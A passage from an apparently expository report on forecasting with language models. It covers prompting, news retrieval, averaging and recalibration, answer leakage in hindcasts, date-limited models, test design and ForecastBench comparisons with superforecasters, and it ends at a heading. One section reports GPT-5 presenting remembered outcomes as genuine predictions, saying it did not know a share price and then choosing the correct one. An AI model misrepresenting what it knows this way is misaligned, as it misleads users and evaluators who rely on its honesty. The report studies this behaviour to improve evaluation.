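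Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. One asked the models to reason in a Bayesian way, updating a starting probability on each piece of evidence, and it raised the Brier score by 0.030. With this prompt, forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, although the models had no new information to justify the extra confidence. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried longer prompts that combined the better ideas, as well as prompts from AI companies and published research. Again none reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters made the forecasts worse.

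Pratt and colleagues had already given an older Google model instructions based on superforecasters' habits, but it did not consistently beat an internal betting market of Google employees. The model tended to assign low probabilities to events, which can earn a good score when most questions resolve as "no". Such a model would do well on a list of quiet countries but miss Varenia's price rise.

Giving a model relevant texts improves its forecasts more than changing its instructions does. When Chandak and colleagues gave models relevant news passages, accuracy rose by 9 to 18%, even though all the passages dated from at least a month before the outcome.

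### When added news does harm

News doesn't always help. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions, with and without ten short news extracts. One question was whether US tariffs on China would go above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, one model answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines from April and May that suggested tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65. The correct answer was no. The headlines reported only a possible rise, but the question required tariffs to pass 150% by the deadline, so even a rise to exactly 150% would not have counted.

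Recent news can also lead a model to give too little weight to longer experience. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model correctly answered no, but it changed its answer after reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets. News can also make a model misread the question. When the model was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that event instead.

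The effect of news depended on the subject. News raised the four models' average share of correct answers on finance from 47% to 59%, but lowered it on entertainment from 63% to 49% and on geopolitics from 85% to 80%. The share on politics barely changed. Each category had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's result by four points. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did at least as well with news as without it in every category, which suggests that news is less likely to mislead better models.

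I have used accuracy here because some of the published Brier scores can't be right.

GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions right. If every yes or no answer matched its stated probability, its score could be at most 0.34, but the published score is 0.40. Some models may have given their confidence in "no" and had it scored as the probability of "yes".

For Varenia, the remedy is to separate rumours from statements by people who can set the price, and to check that each passage is about the official price of petrol and not, for example, diesel.

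### One probability from several runs

A model that runs its own searches can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Murphy shows this with a question on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. His system keeps a running record of its probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. In one run, the probability started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% after the system found President Trump's order and Google's change to its maps. It ended at 28%, after the system inferred that WorldAtlas used fixed images that someone would have to redraw. The other four runs missed this. The average of all five was 57%, but the site didn't make the change.

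Averaging did worse than the best run here, but it helps over many questions, since nobody knows in advance which run will be best. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging ten runs of a system built on GPT-5.1 cut its Brier score by 6.6%. More elaborate methods have a mixed record. Alur and colleagues report that asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number does worse than the plain average, because the model gives too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervising model that looks for disagreements and runs new searches to settle them. Murphy's version of this supervising model did worse than the average.

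Five runs on Varenia give 20%, 30%, 35%, 35% and 55%, which average 35%. The forecaster then asks the opposite question, whether the price will *not* rise by 10%, and the runs average 75%. The two answers add up to 110%, so they can't both be right. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 30% and 70%.

In tests by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, this kind of arithmetic repair lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. A small model trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting answers before revising them lowered it by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the model lowered it by 2.7%. A contradiction is therefore most useful as a sign that one run has found something the others overlooked. In Varenia, one run might have found a law that requires parliament to approve the new price.

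The next step is to recalibrate, which means correcting a habitual error in the probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. A common correction, Platt scaling, is

corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds

where a and b come from earlier forecasts with known outcomes. If b is more than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, Varenia's 30% would become 22%.

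This correction helped in the 2025 system, but Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the tests by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, it made the Brier score 1.7% worse. A correction that helps when one model's forecasts are too cautious can make another's overconfident. The Varenian forecaster has no long record of forecasts from this model, so leaving the figure at 30% is safer.

### When a new statement arrives

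By 30 April the price has not changed. Half the time has gone, so the forecast should fall even if nobody has said anything. If the risk of a rise is constant, the chance of no rise in two months is √0.70, or 84%, so the chance of a rise in the remaining two months is 16%.

On 2 May the finance minister tells parliament that he will review the petrol price this month. The forecaster judges that the minister is three times as likely to say this if a rise is coming than if it is not. The odds of a rise go from 16:84 to 48:84, a probability of 36%. Newspaper reports of the speech the next day should not change that probability.

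*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether language models can make such revisions themselves. The researchers paired questions from Metaculus with 1,613 news items and compared how models and the site's forecasters changed their probabilities. They conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough, though their main results give this only weak support. The direction of the models' changes (up, down or no change) matched that of the human forecasters in only 22% to 35% of cases, and picking at random would match about a third. Part of the problem may be that the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't register small changes. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched people 49% of the time. Giving it the whole series of news items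 instead of the latest one reduced this to 44%.

These models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the results may not apply to the much larger models forecasters now use. In the WorldAtlas example, a large model changed its forecast by 60 points after one search, so its problem was not that it updated too little.

Another approach is to have the model estimate the likelihood ratios and leave the arithmetic to a program. Murphy asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event was going to happen, and again if it wasn't. With ratings of 8 and 2, and 0.5 added to each to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio is 8.5 ÷ 2.5 = 3.4. The program multiplies the logarithm of each ratio by a factor that allows for overlapping evidence, then adds up the results. The best version used a factor of 0.35, which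 shrinks a ratio of 3.4 to about 1.5. On 80 questions, its Brier score was about 0.117, worse than the 0.088 achieved when the model stated a new probability at each step. Models seem to be poor at estimating likelihood ratios, though these remain the right way to think about evidence.

### Forecasting the words themselves

Sometimes the event to be forecast is itself a statement. Kalshi, an American prediction market, offers contracts on whether a company will use a particular word in its next earnings call, where executives discuss results with investors. The call's transcript determines the outcome. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 of these contracts, a week before each call, and varied what the model could read.

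| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 0.264 |
| Model with up to 100 news items | 0.237 |
| Model with the transcript of the previous call | 0.204 |
| Model with news and transcript | 0.199 |
| Model with news, transcript and market price | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| Mixture of 70% market price and 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

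With no texts, the model did worse than always forecasting 50%. The executives' own words helped more than news about the company, and adding the news to the transcript made little further difference. However, the news items were only titles and short extracts, while the transcript was complete.

The market still did better than the model. In the 70 cases where they fell on opposite sides of 50%, the price was closer to the outcome 42 times. The mixture beat the price by only 0.001, too little to show that the model added information traders did not already have. The wording of the instructions mattered more here than in the experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues, perhaps because the instructions here included how to use a useful piece of information.

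Companies often return to the same subjects, so the vocabulary of one earnings call is a good guide to that of the next, but it doesn't necessarily predict what the company will do. An executive could also settle one of these contracts just by saying the word, whereas raising the price of petrol takes a government decision.

### Training on questions with known answers

On 9 June Varenia's gazette announces a rise of 12%. The last forecast, 36%, has a Brier score of 0.41. The question and its outcome can now help train a model through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write out the correct reasoning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

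A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite good support. Yes-or-no questions make this worse, because bad reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right answer.

Chandak and colleagues therefore trained models on questions with a name or place as the answer, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister by 17 July 2025. They started with about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, with background, a deadline and an answer taken from the article. Another rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer and kept the best of the rest. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search removed any it had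 missed. About 52,000 questions remained. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct. One possible reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is p, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when the model reports its true chance, q = p, and the average reward is then p². For an answer with p = 0.1, that is only 0.01, hardly better than the zero the model gets for saying "Unknown" with a probability of zero. A model trained on this reward did that on about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer. This raises the average reward in the p = 0.1 case to 0.11 and leaves the best q unchanged, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. The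 share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

They tested the result on 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the training material ended. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on a combined score for accuracy and calibration, though some larger models still gave more correct answers. The training left out open-ended questions with numerical answers, so this result is little evidence that the model can forecast the size of a fall in growth. News outlets are also late to report some events, such as scientific breakthroughs, which makes those events easier to "predict" from earlier articles.

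Other researchers have trained models to search for evidence as well as to give the final answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, divide a forecaster's error into an information gap, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, caused by misjudging the evidence it found. In Varenia, missing the finance minister's speech would fall under the information gap, while finding it but giving it too little weight would fall under the reporting gap.

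They trained a model on 1,028 betting-market questions and had it search and forecast at several dates before each outcome, so that each event provided several training examples. On new questions, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The Brier scores are high because many questions had more than two possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model was only slightly better than that before training. Further tests showed that both its searching and its judging had improved.

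A model can search less and still become better calibrated. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model trained on more than 2,100 betting-market questions went from 3.8 to 2.25 searches per attempt, while its calibration improved by 30 to 40%. On 265 questions, it effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the Brier score (0.254 against 0.256), at about a twentieth of the cost.

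## Testing forecasts without letting the answer leak in

Many of the scores above come from hindcasts, which are quick to run but open to leakage. A model with a Brier score of 0.10 on last year's elections may be an excellent forecaster, or it may have had access to the results.

### How the answer gets in

Answers leak most directly through the training data. A model trained on news from November 2024 can recall the result of that month's US presidential election instead of forecasting it. Researchers therefore prefer to test models on events after the knowledge cutoff, but the cutoff is often uncertain, as GPT-4o's answer about the Biden–Xi meeting suggested. Paleka and colleagues point out that companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The stated date may cover only the main body of training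 text, not the examples of preferred answers that developers collect afterwards. Companies also give chatbots standing instructions, which can contain news. Claude's reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. It is safer to test a model on events after its release date than on events after its stated cutoff.

Search can also leak the answer, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to pages from January to September 2024. One result had a January date but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

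Search rankings can also leak information, even if every page predates the event being forecast. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 brought up articles on US politics, though few people linked the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that hindsight caused these rankings, but they can't prove it.

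*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such leaks are. The researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. A third of the 38,879 pages contained information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page stated it. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and it agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample.

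Some of the pages had changed since publication. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, which revealed the answer to a 2021 question about whether North Korea would test another intercontinental missile. A 2016 article revealed the same answer in a sidebar of newer stories. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran revealed an answer by omission. It ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, and the question was whether there would be one by 2024.

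These leaks accounted for almost all of the apparent benefit of search in a test on 93 questions from 2025. A model that read the pages with strong hints or answers had a Brier score of 0.108. With only clean pages it scored 0.242, about the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages. El Lahib and colleagues had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

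Deleting the leaky pages afterwards introduces another error. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the corrected article, but a forecaster at the time would have read the original and been misled. Searching page copies that an archive saved before the event, as Chandak and colleagues did, is better, though a modern search engine may still use later information to rank those copies.

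The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues compare a hindcast to a question from a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks you to bet on whether humans will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't yet know who had won. Similarly, a forecaster in 2021 could not have known whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question with a known answer, that answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions used to test Halawi's system had resolved early in this way.

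Other questions exist only because something happened. A question that a language model writes from a news article may be about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question almost gives away its answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small model from 2021 on one set of questions written from news, without giving it any articles. It got up to 80% of the four-option questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same method reached only 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Questions whose answer is a name can have this problem too. A question about who will become Ukraine's next prime minister by 17 July reveals that the country will have a new one by then.

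### What models remember about the economy

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only each figure's name and date. For dates before its training cutoff of October 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points on the US unemployment rate and 0.15 points on quarterly GDP growth. After the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points. They also showed GPT-4o front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without their dates, and it gave the right month and year for 90% of the days before the cutoff and 21% of the days after.

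The model's memory was better for famous companies than for obscure ones. Its average error in recalling month-end share prices from the ten years before the cutoff was about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. Using small companies in a hindcast therefore reduces leakage from the model's memory but doesn't eliminate it.

A model's memory of later events can also distort an index built from text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing that a reader at the time might have called optimistic. A model that has learned about the 2008 crash may score it as negative, and an index made from such scores would seem to have predicted the crash. The researchers suggest asking whether an analyst who knew what happened next would answer differently. Hindsight wouldn't change a list of the names in a document, but it probably would change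 a score for how hostile a leader's speeches are if the model knows that he later started a war.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, asking it to predict US growth for each quarter using only knowledge from before 2010. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), the model's answers on whether growth exceeded 2.5% were right for 98% of the later quarters. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right for 69% of the rest.

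That lower figure doesn't show that the instruction worked. The model may have stopped using what it had memorized, or it may have imitated someone who didn't know the outcome. A correct answer could likewise come from skill or from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a researcher who sees only the model's answers can't tell these explanations apart, whatever the instructions.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that GPT-5 could present remembered outcomes as predictions. They asked it to predict past economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each option paired a value with a statement that the model either already knew the outcome or was predicting it. With no date in the question, GPT-5 chose an "already known" option 39% of the time. When told to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, it did so only 1% of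 the time, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. Guessing would have scored about 27%. In one case, told to imagine that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 answered that it did not know what Intel's share price would be at the end of January, then picked the correct price, $55.51, from four options.

The same thing happens with political questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 questions from Metaculus, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after it. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this advantage overall. The instruction removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily.

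The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models with different cutoffs on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September (lower is better). On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1, so its lead on the 2024 questions probably came from memory.

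Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether the answer has leaked in. Models trained to reason at length before answering avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of cases, but they still kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did.

### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can also remove the details that would let a model recognise an event, but this doesn't always work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced the names, places, dates and numbers in executives' opening remarks on earnings calls with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. It correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a masked text that mentioned production delays, a big order from abroad and a change in tax law.

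Masking works better on short texts. From a single masked headline, the model could name the company only 7.5% of the time, even for the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. But a headline that could be about any company gives little basis for a forecast. A headline about a smartphone maker reporting weak demand in China in late 2018 is useful, but the company is obviously Apple. A masked speech by a head of state would have the same problem, since the details that make a threat credible also identify the country.

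### Models trained only on the past

The cleanest way to prevent recall is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two models for each year from 1999 to 2024, one for representing texts and one for generating them. To check for leaks, they tested whether the text-representing models could fill in the name of the president inaugurated after each US election. No model gave the name of a first-time president whose election came after its training data ended. The 2020 model gave Trump as the winner in 2024, but he was president when its data ended, so his name was an easy guess.

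Researchers can also use such models to measure how much hindsight improves forecasts. He and colleagues used theirs to predict the next day's share returns from financial news, then simulated trading on the predictions. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 4.80 with their model and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, which is more than fifty times larger and was trained on data up to 2023. The difference could easily be chance. They concluded that hindsight had little effect on performance in this task.

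Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, found a clearer effect. They trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and had them label 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. A rise of one standard deviation in the label went with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher when the model's training data ended before the headline appeared. When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, the figure was 0.33, so hindsight made the labels look about a sixth more useful. The two studies may differ because He and colleagues used a statistical model to turn the text into a forecast, while Yan and colleagues used the language model's labels directly. Neither result can be applied to wars or elections, because their outcomes appear in far more of a model's training text than one day's share price does.

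Preventing leaks in this way takes care at every stage. Developers normally use examples written by people or newer models to teach a model to follow instructions, and these examples can contain later knowledge. Yan and colleagues instead made examples from each year's documents, using only words from the source document and connecting words such as "and".

The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are less capable. The models of Yan and colleagues have 1.3 billion parameters, and those He and colleagues built to represent text have only 149 million. When Qian and colleagues tested several date-limited models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on past economic figures, the models did no better than chance, even on years their training covered. Such models could hardly leak figures they had never learned, but their failure to foresee an event would be little evidence of what a much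 larger model could have done. Date-limited models are improving. Those in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have 4 billion parameters and approach the performance of strong open models of about that size.

Researchers can test a leading model only on events after its training cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that most models' recall of monthly figures ended at or before the stated cutoff. GPT-5's ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer's date implied, and Llama 3.3's faded in mid-2021, ten quarters before its official cutoff. But a model may have information about a coup even if it can't reproduce that month's inflation rate, so a gap of a few months after the cutoff is still wise. New models also have recent cutoffs, which leaves few resolved questions to test them on.

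### Designing a prospective test

Prospective tests, such as ForecastBench and Zhao and colleagues' live test of economic nowcasts, prevent outcomes from leaking in, but researchers can still fool themselves when choosing what to count.

Before the first forecast, researchers should deposit a plan somewhere they can't alter it. The plan should list the questions, the rules for settling them, the exact version of the model, the model's instructions and the forecast dates. The researchers should save each forecast with the time and the texts the model read. If settling a question takes judgement, such as whether a later paper matches a predicted idea, the judge should not know who made the prediction.

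The plan should also name one primary measure, such as the average Brier score 30 days before the deadline. Suppose a study compares five models on four measures and none of the models has any real advantage. If the 20 comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers who choose their measure afterwards can report only that comparison.

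The share of correct answers is a poor primary measure, because it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The Brier score, where lower is better, improves on this, but it depends on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the coin tosses scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, gets the better overall score of about 0.10. A test of how well a forecaster predicts coups should therefore score the questions on coups separately.

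The test also needs a simple baseline, such as the base rate or a forecast that nothing will change. If the test is meant to show what an actor's words contribute, the same model should also forecast without them, as in the Varenian example.

### How many questions are enough

All the forecasters should answer the same questions on the same dates, so that researchers can compare them question by question. Two forecasters will usually both do badly on a surprise and well on an easy question, so subtracting one's score from the other's removes much of this shared variation. If each forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.82, the standard deviation of the paired differences is √(2 × 0.25² × 0.18) = 0.15.

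Let σ be that standard deviation and δ the true difference in average Brier score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, n is 7.84 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,760. If the forecasters had answered different questions, each would have needed about 9,800.

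A difference of 0.02 would take only about 440 questions, because doubling the difference divides the number by four. Many published tests use fewer. With 200 questions, a real difference of 0.01 would be statistically significant only about 15% of the time. The tie with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Do Your Own Research* was based on 265 questions. If the paired differences varied as much as in this example, the true difference could be almost 0.02 in either direction.

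These numbers are calculated as if the questions were independent, which they often aren't. The result of the 2024 US election, for example, affected the answers to dozens of questions about 2025, from student loans to tariffs. Paleka and colleagues use coins to show how this rewards gambling. A hidden coin decides whether every coin in a series will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. An honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, gives heads a 50% chance each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler says 67% each time and has an expected score of 0.22 if the hidden coin favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails. The gambler's average is worse, at 0.28, but the gambler will still beat the honest forecaster about half the time, even over thousands of tosses. Detecting the gamble requires repeating the series with new hidden coins, so a good test of forecasting covers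 several separate periods or countries.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose the 1,760 questions come from 88 events, with 20 questions on each, and r is 0.2. The divisor is 4.8, so they are worth about 370. Repeated forecasts of one question on different days form a group too. When researchers calculate the margin of error, they should treat each group as a unit, for example by resampling whole events instead of single questions.

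### When high accuracy means nothing

Suppose that a certain kind of political crisis begins in 1% of country-months (one country observed for one month). An alarm goes off before 80% of crises, and in 5% of the months when no crisis follows. In 10,000 country-months, the results would be:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
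| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms come before a crisis, so an alarm is right about 14% of the time. The likelihood ratio is high, at 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, but the odds of a crisis start at only 1 to 99. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are so many more quiet months than months before a crisis.

This system classifies 94.9% of country-months correctly. A program that never raises an alarm gets 99% right but is useless. This system is useful because the probability of a crisis rises from 1% to 14% when it raises an alarm and falls to 0.2% when it doesn't.

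A forecaster has to use those probabilities to benefit from the alarm. Saying 100% after each alarm and 0% otherwise gives a Brier score of 0.052, far worse than the 0.0099 from saying 1% every month. Saying 14% after an alarm and 0.2% otherwise gives 0.0089. This removes a tenth of the error from saying 1% every month, though the improvement of 0.001 looks small next to the differences discussed above.

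Rare events also make prospective tests slow. With 170 countries, it takes almost five years to collect 10,000 country-months containing 100 crises. Researchers who study political crises may therefore be tempted to use hindcasts, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that instructions to forget worked worst on politics.

Forecasters can also appear skilled when they predict things that rarely change. ForecastBench includes questions on whether a swimmer will still hold a world record and whether a vaccine for a given disease will exist by a certain date. A forecaster who always expects no change will usually be right. In the data of Qian and colleagues, the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so a program that always answers "unchanged" scores 78% without reading anything from the central bank, even though it misses every rise and cut. Qian and colleagues therefore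 calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and months with no change, and averaged the three figures. Always answering "unchanged" scores 33% on that measure.

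## Comparing the forecast with markets, experts and statistical models

People who want a forecast can usually get one without a language model. A prediction market's contracts pay out if an event happens, so their price works as a probability. Superforecasters research a question, discuss it and combine their estimates. Expert surveys collect specialists' estimates, and are the source of the professional consensus on economic data. Time-series models project a quantity from its past values, and conflict early-warning models forecast violence largely from records of past violence.

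A language model might be more accurate than these forecasts, or less accurate but still able to correct some of their errors. Most of the public debate has been about whether models beat people, and most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Karger and Tetlock, runs ForecastBench and publishes new questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the current format, in which each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and regularly updated figures. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets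 and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. A forecaster's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves.

Today's models answer different questions than the superforecasters did, so ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error on the day the forecasts are due. If the market gives an event 80% and it doesn't happen, the market's error is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has an error of 0.49 and an adjusted score of −0.15, so this forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each one's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it, allowing for how well those forecasters did on other questions.

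Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A higher index is better. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, a Brier score of 0.09 gives 70%, and perfect foresight gives 100%.

### From a human lead to near parity

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 ForecastBench questions. They began alone, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues took the group's median forecast for each question, and these medians had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecasts of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

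By October 2025 the best model had overtaken the public but still trailed the superforecasters, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The Institute then let outside teams enter systems that used search, extra training or several models working together. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that in early 2026 the superforecasters still led by 0.017. After the switch to the Brier Index, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and expected models to match the superforecasters in about May 2027.

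Parity came sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. In an early ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

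"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The Institute calculated that if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time for Cassi and 14% to 16% of the time for the others. The human sample is also too small to reveal a modest difference, because only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026. The Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with the systems outperforming the superforecasters.

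### The dispute over parity

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the Institute had compared systems that keep improving with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. The company added that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do best in teams that revise their estimates as news comes in. The complaint about the date is fair, and the Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. But the company overstates how much the forecasters worked alone, since the second half of the exercise was a group discussion.

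The published index makes this worse. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an online reanalysis of ForecastBench's data, points out that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and the newer ones had been harder. Cassi's 76.6 in August is therefore comparable with the superforecasters' score on the same day, which it beat by one point, but not with their 80.3 in April.

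The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results were available by early December. Meanwhile, Metaculus has run live contests between bots and people. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answered 99 questions that bots also answered. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so no bot could join the team through luck on these 99 questions.

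For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b ÷ p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure.

| Tournament | Average score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
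| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the bots always gave the actual outcome 50%, a score of −20 would mean that the professionals gave it 61%. A score of −0.26 would mean that they gave it 50.1%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. These contests use short-term questions, but their human forecasts are up to date and the best bots still nearly match them, so the age of ForecastBench's human scores probably doesn't explain its result. The best individual forecasters may still be human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

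Another objection is that ForecastBench tests so many systems that one is bound to do well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the Institute's surveys: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This is a good reason to distrust a single system at the top of the table. It is less convincing when systems from three separate companies reach the top, and it doesn't apply to the Metaculus bot team, whose result came from other questions.

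### Copying the market price

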